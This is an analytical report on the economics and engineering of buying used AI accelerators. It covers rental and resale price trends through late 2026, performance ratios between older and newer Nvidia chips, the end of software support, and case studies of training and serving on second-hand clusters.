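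His argument about electricity is the more serious reason to doubt that old chips will hold their value. In a data center with a fixed power supply, chips that do more work per watt earn more, so a working H100 could become worth almost nothing to its owner.

Kshirsagar also proposed judging demand for old chips by their rents, which in his view were too low to suggest strong demand. H100 rents had fallen from over $8 an hour to between $2 and $2.50, and A100s rented for $1.35, which he took to be little more than the cost of running them. He expected old chips to keep some value, but to sell for too little to justify the five or six years over which cloud companies spread their cost in their accounts.

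Those companies do not agree on the right period either. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the speed of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. Philpot argues for longer lives and points to Microsoft, which rented out V100s until September 2025, about seven and a half years after launch. At that age, the fitted curve gives a price of about $140 for a 16 GB V100. Both sides can be partly right, because a chip can earn rent for years in a server that already has power and cooling and still sell for very little once its owner removes it.

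### Rents and resale prices since late 2025

The evidence went against Kshirsagar within months, by his own test. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of 38%. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. It also helps AI labs find GPUs to rent, so it has customers on both sides of the market. Still, contract prices are better evidence than posted hourly rates, which providers may leave unchanged for months and then change all at once.

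SemiAnalysis attributes the rise partly to AI agents and image and video generators, which use a great deal of compute. Memory chips also became much more expensive, so server makers raised their prices, and some cloud companies delayed new data centers in response. Customers who would have moved to Blackwell chips kept their Hoppers, so the more efficient chips did less to lower the value of the older ones.

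Rents kept rising after March, with large swings. The trading platform Ornn recorded an H100 rent of $3.28 in early September, up 22% in a month (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). In late November, Silicon Data's index was about $3.11, nearly 60% higher than a year before (星島日報, *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成*, 2026). CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told investors that prices for its Ampere and Hopper chips had risen 30 to 50% in one quarter. H100 rents were still lower than when Silicon Data began its index in September 2024.

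Resale prices also rose, but by less. Barkr tracks used GPU prices with an index that starts at 100 in July 2024 and adjusts for changes in the mix of models on sale. The index rose 12%, from 105.5 in December 2025 to a record 118.2 in March 2026.

The evidence fits the claim that resale prices follow rents slowly and only partly. Barkr makes a stronger claim, that the resale and rental markets have separated, because H100 rents were 60 to 70% below their 2024 peak when its resale index set its record. That comparison is misleading because rents peaked in early 2024, before the index begins, and by Barkr's own account a used H100 cost more than $40,000 in late 2023. Both prices therefore fell a long way after the first shortage and rose during the second.

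There is a simple reason for the two to be linked. A company that buys a chip to rent it out should pay no more than it expects to earn:

value of a chip ≈ (rent per hour − running cost per hour) × hours rented over its remaining life

A careful buyer would also discount later income and add any final resale value. Suppose running an H100 costs $1 an hour. A rise in rent from $1.70 to $2.35 then nearly doubles the owner's margin, from $0.70 to $1.35. Used prices did not rise in proportion, presumably because buyers did not expect the higher rent to last for the chip's whole life. Old chips are risky to own because their rents are closer to their running costs, so a modest fall in rent can wipe out the margin.

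### The late-2026 reports of falling rents

The first signs of a surplus appeared in late November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which summarized that report, said rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40% within weeks. One cause was a new US export-control order, which temporarily left more chips on the American market. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers had also reduced demand.

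Elon Musk's SpaceX cut the rent it charges for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. Musk confirmed the cut but said prices for large training clusters were still rising. Even the reduced rents are several times the $1.73 to $2.60 that SemiAnalysis models for the B200, so anyone who budgets from the modeled rates could be badly short of money.

In early December, brokers told The Information that some AI startups were trying to offload rented servers they did not need. One was a well-known company that earns tens of millions of dollars a month, according to *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026). This capacity competes directly with cloud companies' offers, and a small firm might get a good price on the unused months of someone else's contract.

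These reports mostly concern the newest chips. In the week to 28 November, rents for the H100, H200 and B200 rose and only the B300's fell, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). By Ornn's measure, the B200's hourly rent fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. It is too early to tell whether the surplus will spread to older chips, but it probably will if Blackwell rents keep falling, because the shortage of Blackwells was a major reason H100s stayed expensive.

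### When a buyer can get a good price

A small firm most wants its own chips when it cannot rent any, but used chips are cheap in a surplus, when rentals are cheap too. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis found that half of the providers it asked for 64 Hopper GPUs were completely sold out. Barkr's resale index reached its record in the same months, so a firm that turned to the used market then would have paid the highest prices in nearly two years.

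A shortage of credit could break this pattern. The financial website ZeroHedge suggested that part of the 2026 rise in rents came from lenders lending less against chips, which forced companies that would have bought hardware to rent it. If so, tighter credit raises rents and removes bidders from the used market. A university or firm with cash could then buy chips cheaply while renting was expensive. The suggestion is plausible, but no resale figures from late 2026 are available to test it.

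A buyer that cloud providers won't rent to at any price can buy chips during a surplus and keep them until it needs them. Policy may sometimes create that surplus. If an export order leaves unsold chips in the United States, as the November reports describe, prices fall for every domestic buyer, including groups that American clouds have turned away.

For a well-funded group, though, the price cycle may not matter much. At the exchange's range for SXM modules, 1,000 used H100s would cost $22 million to $27 million before servers and networking, and a 30% fall in price would save about $7 million. That difference could decide whether a startup goes ahead, but the higher price would be unlikely to stop a government or a rich backer. The cycle hardly matters to anyone buying the cheapest chips, because a thousand 16 GB V100s cost about $60,000 at the March 2026 price, and the buyer's main expense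 would be servers and electricity.

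## Measuring what an older chip loses in training

To compare a used chip with a new one, a buyer needs to know how many old chips do the work of one new chip. Datasheet speeds give only part of the answer, because older chips also lack some number formats, hold less data, exchange it more slowly, use more energy for the same work and run older software. Engineers can recover some of these losses, but doing so usually takes more staff than a small firm has.

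### From peak speed to effective speed

Leaving time out of the formula for training compute gives a cluster's effective speed:

effective speed = chips × peak speed × utilization

With peak 16-bit speeds in teraFLOP/s, the number of A100s that match one B200 is:

A100s per B200 = (2,250 ÷ 312) × (B200 utilization ÷ A100 utilization)

If both chips reach the same utilization, one B200 does the work of 7.2 A100s, slightly less than a server with eight. But the B200 can also train with 8-bit numbers, at a peak of 4,500 teraFLOP/s according to SemiAnalysis. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and has to stay at 16 bits, so matching a B200 that trains with 8-bit numbers takes 14.4 A100s.

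Differences in utilization can change these numbers a lot. If a developer gets 40% of peak from its A100s but would get only 30% from a B200 in 8-bit mode, about 11 A100s match one B200. New chips often reach a lower share of their peak because it is harder to deliver data quickly enough to keep up with their faster arithmetic.

The gap also depends on what limits the job. The table below shows how many of each older chip it takes to match one B200 on each measure. The V100 and A100 figures are for the versions with the most memory. The last column compares the energy each chip needs for one 16-bit operation, at maximum power and peak speed.

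| Chip | 16-bit speed | Speed in the best format up to 8 bits | Memory size | Memory bandwidth | Links within a server | Energy per operation, relative to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 18 | 36 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 6 | 5.4× |
| A100 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 3 | 2.9× |
| H100 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.6× |

The H100 trails the B200 by a similar factor on nearly every measure, so a buyer can treat it as a little less than half a B200. The A100 and V100 have fallen further behind in arithmetic than in memory or links. They are therefore least competitive at training large language models, which consists mostly of big matrix multiplications, and do better on work limited by memory speed.

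### Number formats

Each recent generation of chips has added a shorter number format, and much of the advertised gain in speed comes from using it. A chip without the format can't get that gain through better programming.

The V100's fast matrix units accept one 16-bit format, FP16, whose largest value is 65,504. FP16 also rounds very small values to zero, including some gradients, the often small numbers used to adjust the model during training. Developers work around this by multiplying the gradients by a large constant and dividing it out later, but they sometimes have to discard a training step because a value becomes too large. The A100 introduced bfloat16 to Nvidia's chips, a 16-bit format that is less precise than 32-bit numbers but covers the same range, which mostly removes the problem.

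This matters to anyone adapting an existing model on V100s. Developers now train most open-weight models in bfloat16, and some of these models produce values too large for FP16. The V100 can run such a model in 32-bit arithmetic, but at about an eighth of its 16-bit peak speed.

The H100 added 8-bit floating point, and the B200 added 4-bit. Halving the length of the numbers can roughly double a chip's peak speed, and shorter numbers also take less memory and less time to send between chips. Developers usually keep the most sensitive calculations in 16 or 32 bits, so a training run seldom gets the full doubling. Four-bit training is newer and harder to keep accurate. If it becomes routine, the H100 will also fall further behind, because the B200's 4-bit peak of 9,000 teraFLOP/s is about 4.5 times the H100's 8-bit peak.

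The next generation, Rubin, widens the gap further. NVIDIA's preliminary figure for its 8-bit training speed is 17,500 teraFLOP/s, which is 56 times the A100's 16-bit peak.

### Memory, links and energy

Training needs memory for much more than the model itself. With a common method, each parameter takes about 16 bytes: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that guide its updates. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1,120 GB, not counting the intermediate results of each calculation.

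Nvidia lists 1,440 GB of memory for its eight-GPU B200 server, so the whole job fits in one machine. The same job would take two servers of H100s or 80 GB A100s, five of 32 GB V100s, or nine of 16 GB V100s. A cheap 16 GB V100 may therefore be a poor bargain even for a buyer in no hurry.

Spreading a model over more servers slows training because the connections between servers are much slower than those inside them. In an A100 server, the internal links, which Nvidia calls NVLink, carry 600 GB a second to and from each chip. A network card of the same period carries about 25 GB a second. Developers can reduce the memory needed by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, or by moving some data to the server's ordinary memory, but both methods also slow training.

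In a benchmark based on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, NVIDIA needed a cluster of 256 H100s to run each chip at its best speed, but only 64 of the newer B200s. A small cluster of older chips can thus be inefficient as well as slow, because the model takes up memory that the developer could otherwise use to keep the chips busy.

The H200 gives a rough measure of how much memory matters, since it has the same processor as the H100 but 1.8 times the memory and 1.4 times the bandwidth. NVIDIA found it about 16% faster than the H100 at adapting a 70-billion-parameter model on one eight-GPU server. More memory therefore helps modestly when the job already fits, but much more when it saves the developer from adding servers.

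Older chips also use more energy for each operation. At 16 bits, the A100 uses nearly three times as much as the B200, and the V100 more than five times as much. If the B200 uses 8 bits, both ratios roughly double. These figures cover only the chips. SemiAnalysis puts the B200's total draw at about 1.7 kW, compared with 1 kW for the chip alone. Processors, fans and network equipment account for the difference, and a cluster with many more chips needs more of them.

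### Checking the ratios against MLPerf

Peak speeds come from datasheets, so a buyer should compare them with actual training times. The best public source of these times is MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies train the same model to the same quality, and MLCommons publishes how long each took.

In the round of November 2024, NVIDIA compared the B200 with the H100 on seven tasks:

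| Task | B200 speed relative to H100, per chip |
|---|---|
| Adapting a 70-billion-parameter language model | 2.2 |
| Training GPT-3 | 2.0 |
| Graph neural network | 2.0 |
| Text-to-image model | 1.7 |
| Recommender system | 1.6 |
| Object detection | 1.6 |
| Older language model (BERT) | 1.4 |

The language-model results are close to the ratio of 2.3 expected from peak speeds. The H100 is not as far behind on the other tasks, so a firm that trains image or recommendation models gives up less speed by buying older chips.

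The next round's results are consistent with this. MLCommons (2025) reported that the language-model adaptation task ran 2.1 times as fast as six months earlier, as the industry moved to newer chips and improved its software. The object-detection task ran 1.43 times as fast on systems with 64 processors.

NVIDIA reported that the B200 was about 12 times as fast per chip as the A100 in training GPT-3. The B200's peak speed is 7.2 times the A100's when both run in 16 bits, and 14.4 times when the B200 runs in 8 bits, a format the A100 lacks for training. The differences in peak speed and format are therefore enough to explain the whole gap, if the B200 achieves a somewhat smaller share of its peak than the A100 does.

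The figure of 12 is less certain than the H100 results because MLCommons did not verify the A100 run. NVIDIA, which wants customers to upgrade, also does not specify which software the A100s used. Better software made the H100 1.3 times as fast on this benchmark between June 2023 and November 2024. If the A100 result was old and newer software would speed up that chip as much, the true ratio would be closer to 9.

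A buyer planning to train language models could reasonably assume that 9 to 12 A100s do the work of one B200. At 12 to one, Core 4's lot of 240 A100s would match 20 B200s, or two and a half new servers. Its eBay cluster of 9,600 A100s would match about 800 B200s, rather than the 1,330 implied by 16-bit peak speeds. Twelve A100s also draw up to 4,800 watts, compared with 1,000 watts for one B200.

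NVIDIA's comparison leaves out the V100. If one B200 in 8-bit mode matches 36 V100s, a refurbished rack of 80 V100s matches about two B200s, and the software problems described below could lower that number further.

In a 2025 round, the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, was more than four times as fast as the H100 at training a 405-billion-parameter model and five times as fast at adapting a smaller one, according to Wccftech. On the larger model, it was also nearly twice as fast as its predecessor, the Blackwell GB200. NVIDIA's specifications list Blackwell Ultra as no faster than the B200 at 16 or 8 bits, but with 1.5 times the memory and dense 4-bit speed. The gain probably comes from 4-bit training, the extra memory and better software. Together with the earlier result, this suggests that a GB300 trains at least 24 times as fast as an A100, although the two tests used different models.

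The benchmarks have changed with the hardware. The 2026 round added DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes runs on up to 8,192 Blackwell chips. These results are of little help to a developer choosing between a few dozen A100s and H100s, who would learn more by renting one server of each for a day and timing the intended job.

### The software penalty

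Training programs rely on kernels, short routines that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular kind of chip. A good kernel can be several times as fast as a simple one. Engineers write the best kernels for the newest chips, which have the most customers and often have circuits that older chips lack.

For its 2024 benchmark results, NVIDIA wrote new Blackwell kernels for matrix multiplication and for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word to the others. It also improved some memory transfers using hardware that first appeared in Hopper, so A100 owners can't benefit from that work. The second version of FlashAttention, a widely used open-source attention kernel, requires an Ampere chip or newer, and the third is designed around Hopper. A V100 owner has to use an earlier method or find an unofficial adaptation.

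An owner loses more when the chip's maker ends support. Nvidia GPUs depend on CUDA, the company's software for writing and running programs on its chips. CUDA 13.0, released in August 2025, can no longer build programs for Volta chips such as the V100, and its math libraries no longer work on them, according to Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2025). Owners can still build programs for these chips with any 12.x version.

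Most developers use CUDA through PyTorch, an open-source framework for training models, which has dropped the V100 in stages:

- Nvidia removed Volta from newer versions of its neural-network library, cuDNN. PyTorch could not update to them and keep the V100, so it took Volta out of its CUDA 12.8 builds, as PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains.
- From version 2.11, the default installation uses CUDA 13.0 (PyTorch's *Transitioning PyPI CUDA wheels to CUDA 13.0 as the stable (Release 2.11)*), which does not support the V100. Owners had to find an older CUDA 12.6 build on PyTorch's website.
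- Version 2.14 is the last with a ready-made build for the V100. According to PyTorch's *Notice*, test versions of that build ended on 7 September 2026, and version 2.15 has none.

A V100 will keep working despite this. Its owner can stay on PyTorch 2.14, which remains available to download, or compile a newer version from source. The PyTorch project still checks that its code compiles with CUDA 12.6, so compiling should work for a while. Using the chip will get harder as new models and tools come to require later versions. A firm that wants to try each new open-weight model will soon run into this problem, but it may not affect a firm that trains the same kind of model for years.

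The end of software support is a weak obstacle for a group that cloud providers refuse to serve. The group can save copies of the old software, and neither Nvidia nor PyTorch's developers can withdraw those copies. It needs people who can adapt new methods to an old chip, but it would need skilled engineers to run a cluster anyway.

PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* still lists the A100 and H100 generations as supported in every build. Volta lost support about eight years after its release. If Nvidia treats Ampere the same way, the A100 will lose support around 2028, within the working life of a chip bought in 2026.

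### Making up for slow links: Fire-Flyer

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives a detailed account of how far software can make up for cheaper hardware. It describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s built in 2021 by High-Flyer, the investment fund from which DeepSeek later emerged. The chips were new, so the cluster does not test aging hardware. But High-Flyer chose PCIe cards over the faster SXM modules in Nvidia's own servers, and buyers of used PCIe cards will have the same problems that High-Flyer had.

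In matrix multiplications, each GPU reached 220 teraFLOP/s, compared with 263 for the module version. High-Flyer got about 83% of the speed in servers that cost 60% as much as Nvidia's and drew 2,500 watts instead of 4,200. The communication hardware was much weaker. Each server had one network card for its eight GPUs, while Nvidia's had nine, and at first the GPUs had no NVLink connections.

This was a problem because the chips have to combine their gradients after each training step. Nvidia's standard library for this reached only 1.6 to 4.8 GB a second between the cluster's servers. The engineers wrote a replacement that sends the gradients to each server's CPUs, which add them up while the GPUs keep calculating. The replacement reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB a second, and an image-recognition model trained with it in about half the time it took with PyTorch's standard tool.

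To train large language models, the engineers also had to add NVLink bridges, connectors that join two cards so that the pair can share the work of one layer. With them, going from 64 to 512 GPUs cut the time for one training step of a 13-billion-parameter model from 64.1 to 9.7 seconds. An and colleagues give the efficiency as 91%, but these times work out to about 82% of a perfect eightfold gain.

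When the engineers went from 40 to 320 GPUs, training a 16-billion-parameter model ran at 93% of the ideal speed, but at 640 GPUs it ran at only 76%. Owners of older chips will run into this slowdown sooner, because they need more chips for the same work. At a ratio of 12 A100s to one B200, 640 A100s do the work of about 53 B200s, which are far easier to coordinate.

The bridges also accounted for about 43% of the GPU errors that the team logged in a year. The software required several dozen in-house developers, a cost that is small when spread over 10,000 GPUs but prohibitive for a firm with 100. The team has released some of the tools, including its scheduling system, so later users can avoid part of the work.

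### Training on mixed and weaker chips: Ling

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained a much larger model, Ling-Plus, partly on weaker chips (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Every FLOP Counts*). Ling-Plus is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It uses about 28.8 billion of its 290 billion parameters for each token, so training takes far less arithmetic than its total size suggests.

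The team trained Ling-Plus on 9 trillion tokens, using five kinds of accelerator that it does not name. The last column of the table shows each chip's price divided by its peak speed.

| Device | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | Memory | Price per hour (yuan) | 8-bit floating point | Yuan per hour for 1,000 teraFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 GB | 7 | No | 18.9 |
| B | 120 | 96 GB | 4.5 | No | 37.5 |
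| C | 312 | 80 GB | 10 | No | 32.1 |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | 27.5 | Yes | 27.8 |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | 5.64 | Yes | 38.4 |

Training on one trillion tokens cost about 6.35 million yuan (roughly $880,000) with device D and 5.08 million yuan (roughly $700,000) with lower-specification hardware, a saving of 20%. Over all 9 trillion tokens, the saving would be about 11 million yuan.

This result supports buying old Nvidia chips less strongly than it first appears to. Device D has the H100's speed and memory, and device C has the A100's. At Ant's prices, the A100-like chip costs 15% more per unit of peak speed than the H100-like one, so it would save money only if its utilization were correspondingly higher. Only device A has a lower price per unit of peak speed than D, and it matches none of the Nvidia chips discussed so far.

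*Every FLOP Counts* does not identify the cheaper configuration, but it is most likely device A, since the team compares versions of the model from devices A and D. If so, we can estimate utilization from the published prices. At six FLOP per active parameter for each token, a trillion tokens take about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Device D would have run at about 21% of its peak and device A at about 18%, which would explain why a chip that is 32% cheaper per unit of peak compute saved only 20%.

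The model's quality suffered little, if at all. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the device A version scored 82.3% and the device D version 82.5%. On HumanEval, a programming test, they scored 90.2% and 89.0%. Ling-Plus did about as well as other open-weight models of 2024, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (84.3% on MMLU) and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (81.7%). The team acknowledged that Ling-Plus was weaker than DeepSeek-V3, the best open-weight model of the time.

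Getting equal results from different chips took a lot of work. Each platform rounds numbers and implements operations slightly differently, and the small differences add up over a long run. After one move between platforms, the model stopped learning as expected even though the basic operations had passed their tests. The engineers compared the two systems piece by piece and found errors in how chips exchanged data and how the model chose its experts. A small buyer can avoid most of these problems by using one kind of chip throughout, which is a good reason to prefer a matched lot even when a mixture is cheaper.

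The team also wrote its own tools for finding faults, storing data and letting fast chips continue without waiting for slow ones. The last of these raised training speed by up to 66% in the team's tests. The paper lists more than 70 authors, so this too was work for a large company.

### Finishing on better chips: MoE-DisCo

Another approach uses cheap chips for most of the training and better ones only at the end. In *MoE-DisCo*, Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2026) split a mixture-of-experts model into several smaller models, each with one expert and a copy of the parts that all experts share. They sorted the training text into groups of similar passages and trained each small model on one group. These models exchange no data during training, so slow links between chips don't matter. The researchers then joined the experts, averaged the shared parts and trained the complete model briefly on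 an A100.

The method cut costs by 48% to 70% compared with training the whole model on an A100. In one case, the cost fell from $22.50 to $6.87, and the A100 ran for 1.7 hours instead of 9.9. Assigning passages at random instead of sorting them eliminated the advantage.

However, the experiments were tiny. Ye and colleagues used two models reduced to four experts, with about 2.7 and 3.5 billion parameters according to their names. The most expensive conventional run cost $32. At 40% utilization, it would have used about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the European Union's threshold for models with systemic risk. One of the resulting models scored 25.3% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so the tests can't show whether the method preserves useful abilities. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tried the method on models with 10 billion or more parameters.

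The cheap chips were also RTX 4090s, gaming cards from 2022 that are newer than the A100. The researchers priced them at $0.35 an hour. A V100 has a similar amount of memory but is slower and lacks bfloat16, the number format the researchers used. If the method worked at a larger scale, it would be valuable to owners of old chips because it gets around the chips' small memory and slow links. For now, a buyer should not count on it when deciding how many chips to buy.

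## Turning used parts into a working cluster

New accelerators usually come in complete servers from one manufacturer, with a warranty, but used ones may arrive as a pallet of bare chips. The buyer then has to find servers that fit the chips, connect the servers to each other, and identify and remove the faulty parts. This takes skilled staff, and a buyer who orders the wrong parts may be unable to return them.

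### Boards, network cards and power

Many of the cheapest used GPUs are SXM modules. Nvidia changed their connector between generations, so a V100 module will not fit a board made for A100s, and an A100 module will not fit a board made for H100s. Some modules come from unusual machines. Summit, an American supercomputer that ran until 2024, used IBM servers with POWER9 processors and six V100s each, according to WikiChip. Most AI software targets Intel or AMD processors, so a buyer of such modules would probably want to move them to other boards and would have to find enough of the right type.

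Network cards are easy to overlook. Each eight-GPU server in the V100 cluster that Cao and colleagues built has five, so the 16 servers needed 80 cards, as well as switches and cables. Core 4, a reseller, offers complete racks, which saves the buyer from assembling these parts.

Older chips need more power and cooling for the same work, and the rest of the server adds to the difference. A Summit rack held 108 V100s and drew up to 59 kW, or about 546 watts per GPU, although the chip itself draws at most 300. At that rate, V100s need about 4.3 kW to match one H100's peak 16-bit speed. B200s need about 0.75 kW, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.7 kW for a B200 and its share of the server. A room with 59 kW to spare could therefore hold enough V100s to match about 14 H100s, or enough B200s to match nearly 80.

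### Testing chips and finding replacements

Nvidia's data-center GPUs store the type and date of their memory errors, as Microway's *Check for memory errors on NVIDIA GPUs* explains, so a buyer can ask for this record before paying. A100s and H100s can also replace up to 512 faulty rows of memory with spares, and a chip that has already used many of its spares is a poor purchase.

Testing is worthwhile because a few bad chips tend to cause most of the trouble. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. A single GPU produced 99% of the 38,905 memory errors of one serious kind in Delta's logs, mostly while operators were still testing the machine. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulation study of AI clusters, likewise notes that failures tend to recur in the same servers. The buyer should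 run these tests after assembly, because a loose connection between a GPU and its board can make the GPU disappear from the system.

IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed vendor repair, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). An owner without a warranty has to repair the failed part or replace it.

Replacements for a discontinued chip may be unavailable at any price. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 18,688 GPUs, which began failing in large numbers in 2015. Nvidia no longer made the part, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues. The laboratory eventually replaced about 9,500 GPUs, some of which may have been newly made for it. A small firm can't expect a manufacturer to make discontinued chips for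 it, so it should buy its spares along with the original lot.

Lapsed software support can cause failures too. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes two clusters of A100s at Meta. In late 2023, a driver bug was the main cause of failed jobs on the larger cluster until a patch fixed it. V100 owners will be less likely to get such a patch as Nvidia withdraws support for the chip.

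### A cluster of 128 used V100s

The fullest account of a second-hand AI cluster comes from Cao and colleagues, at the universities of Cambridge and Oxford and the company Quettaflop AI. They built their "DumpsterCluster" entirely from used parts, including the processors, memory and network cards, and ran it for a year. It has 128 V100 GPUs with 16 GB of memory each. Fast links join the GPUs in groups of four, and 100-gigabit network cards connect the servers.

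The hardware cost about $32,000 in 2024, and the team estimates that a copy would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026. A new server with eight B200s costs about $600,000. The copy would have been cheaper than the original only because GPU prices fell. At roughly $200 each, the GPUs accounted for about $25,600 of the 2024 total. The rest of the hardware cost about $6,400 then and would have cost about $14,300 in March 2026. Memory prices may explain much of that increase, since each server contains 256 GB of ordinary memory.

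The team tested the parts in two rounds, first to remove those that arrived faulty and then to find GPUs likely to fail early. It also installed 10% more GPUs than it needed. Cao and colleagues do not report how many parts they rejected, a figure that would help other buyers decide how many extra to order.

A 70-billion-parameter model is far too large for one 16 GB chip. Most serving programs split each layer of a model across the GPUs in a server, which must then exchange results within every layer. The team instead gave each GPU one or more whole layers, forming a pipeline of up to 80 stages in which each GPU passes its output to the next. This needs only about 3 GB a second between chips, well within what the old links can carry. The servers' CPUs handle the transfers while the GPUs keep calculating.

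The table shows how many tokens per second each system processed with Meta's Llama models. The newer chips ran the 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU and the 70-billion-parameter model on eight.

| Model and test | 128 V100s | A100 80 GB | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, long prompts | 223,936 | 12,451 | 29,343 | 62,651 |
| 8B, long answers | 8,128 | 5,919 | 11,506 | 26,037 |
| 8B, sampled conversations | 21,504 | 4,551 | 9,312 | 43,911 |
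| 70B, long prompts | 1,512 | 8,642 | 19,885 | 37,045 |
| 70B, long answers | 2,536 | 5,366 | 10,372 | 24,695 |
| 70B, sampled conversations | 3,520 | 3,402 | 5,265 | 41,857 |

The V100s did well in only one test, long prompts with the small model, where they were 3.6 times as fast as a single B200. With the large model, eight H100s were faster in every test, although 128 V100s have about the same peak speed as 16 H100s. Splitting a large model over many small chips evidently wastes most of their speed. The large model takes about nine times as much arithmetic per token as the small one, but on long prompts, switching to the large model cut the speed of each H100 by a factor of 12 and the speed of the V100 cluster by a factor of 148.

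Even the good result on long prompts may be too high. Every figure for 128 GPUs is an exact multiple of the figure for a group of four or 16, which suggests that the team multiplied measurements from small groups instead of timing the whole cluster. Elsewhere the paper reports that going from four to 128 GPUs made the small model only about 7.6 times as fast, not the 32 times that perfect scaling would give. If the 7.6 figure is right, the cluster is slower than one B200 on long prompts too.

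At its full cost of $22,000, the V100 cluster also gives about 1.1 times as much throughput per dollar as the B200 server on the large model. Cao and colleagues calculate a ratio of 3.2, but they compare the price of a complete B200 server with only the $7,680 cost of the V100s themselves.

The V100s also use much more energy than the B200s. In the test with long prompts, on China's average electricity mix, they emitted 3.7 times as much carbon per million tokens for the small model and 41 times as much for the large one. For the large model, that works out to about 1.7 kWh per million tokens on the V100s and 0.04 kWh on the B200s. Wind power would cut the V100s' emissions from about 1,015 grams per million tokens to 46, but it would not reduce the energy they need.

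The real gap is probably wider. The published emissions imply that each V100 drew about 60 watts on average, a fifth of its maximum, while each B200 drew nearly 60% of its maximum. If the V100s had also drawn nearly 60% of their maximum power, they would have needed almost three times as much energy per token as the paper suggests.

### Why training is harder than serving

The DumpsterCluster served finished models. Nobody trained a model on it, and Cao and colleagues say their approach is mainly suited to serving.

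Memory is one reason. Serving a model at 16 bits takes about two bytes per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB and fits on 16 of these V100s. Training it takes at least eight times as much memory, enough to fill 70 V100s.

Training also makes the chips depend on each other more than serving does. To serve the small model, the cluster can run 32 separate copies on four GPUs each, and the copies exchange no data. In training, the copies have to combine their gradients after every step, which for 8 billion parameters means about 16 GB of data at 16 bits. Long pipelines add further delay, because in ordinary pipeline training the GPUs have to finish one batch and update the model before they start the next, while a server can start a new request as soon as the first GPU is free. If a pipeline has 80 stages and the developer divides each batch into 80 parts, the GPUs are idle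 about half the time.

A failure also disrupts training more than serving. If one GPU fails while the cluster serves the small model, its group of four stops and the other 31 groups carry on. In training, one failed component can halt the whole job, as *MCCL* (2026) notes, and the developer then has to restart from the last saved copy of the model.

Reliability looks like a minor problem for a cluster this small, although Cao and colleagues cite it as a reason to avoid training on used hardware. They logged 58 incidents in a year, or about one every six days, and a training run that saved its progress every hour would lose perhaps an hour of work each time. Memory and communication are better reasons to expect slow training, but how slow it would be has not been tested.

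### Failure rates in A100, H100 and V100 fleets

Of the 58 incidents, 50 needed only a reset. The other eight were failures of five processors, two network cards and one GPU. Cao and colleagues divide the eight by 128 to get an annual failure rate of 6.25%, but that rate combines different kinds of parts. Less than 1% of the GPUs failed, compared with 16% of the 32 processors, so a buyer who tests only the GPUs could miss the weaker components.

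The next table puts this record beside three of Meta's. All four fleets have eight GPUs per server.

| Fleet | Failures per 1,000 server-days | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's larger research cluster, about 16,000 A100s | 6.5 | Hardware or system faults that end a large job |
| Meta's smaller research cluster, about 8,000 A100s | 2.3 | The same |
| Meta's Llama 3 training, 16,384 H100s | 4.2 | All failures, 78% of them in hardware |
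| DumpsterCluster, 128 V100s | 9.9 | All incidents that affected service |

The figures for the research clusters come from Kokolis and colleagues. The Llama 3 rate is calculated from the 466 failures in 54 days that *AIReSim* reports, and the V100 rate from the 58 incidents. The used V100s failed somewhat more often than Meta's chips, though the definitions of failure differ too much for an exact comparison. The rate also changes a lot over time, ranging from about 2.5 to 17.5 within a year on Meta's larger cluster.

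Failures seldom destroy the chip. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) tracked Delta's 448 A100s for 895 days and its 608 H100s for 146 days. The operators replaced four A100s, about 0.4% a year, and two H100s, about 0.8% a year. Both rates are far below McNulty's estimate of 9% a year.

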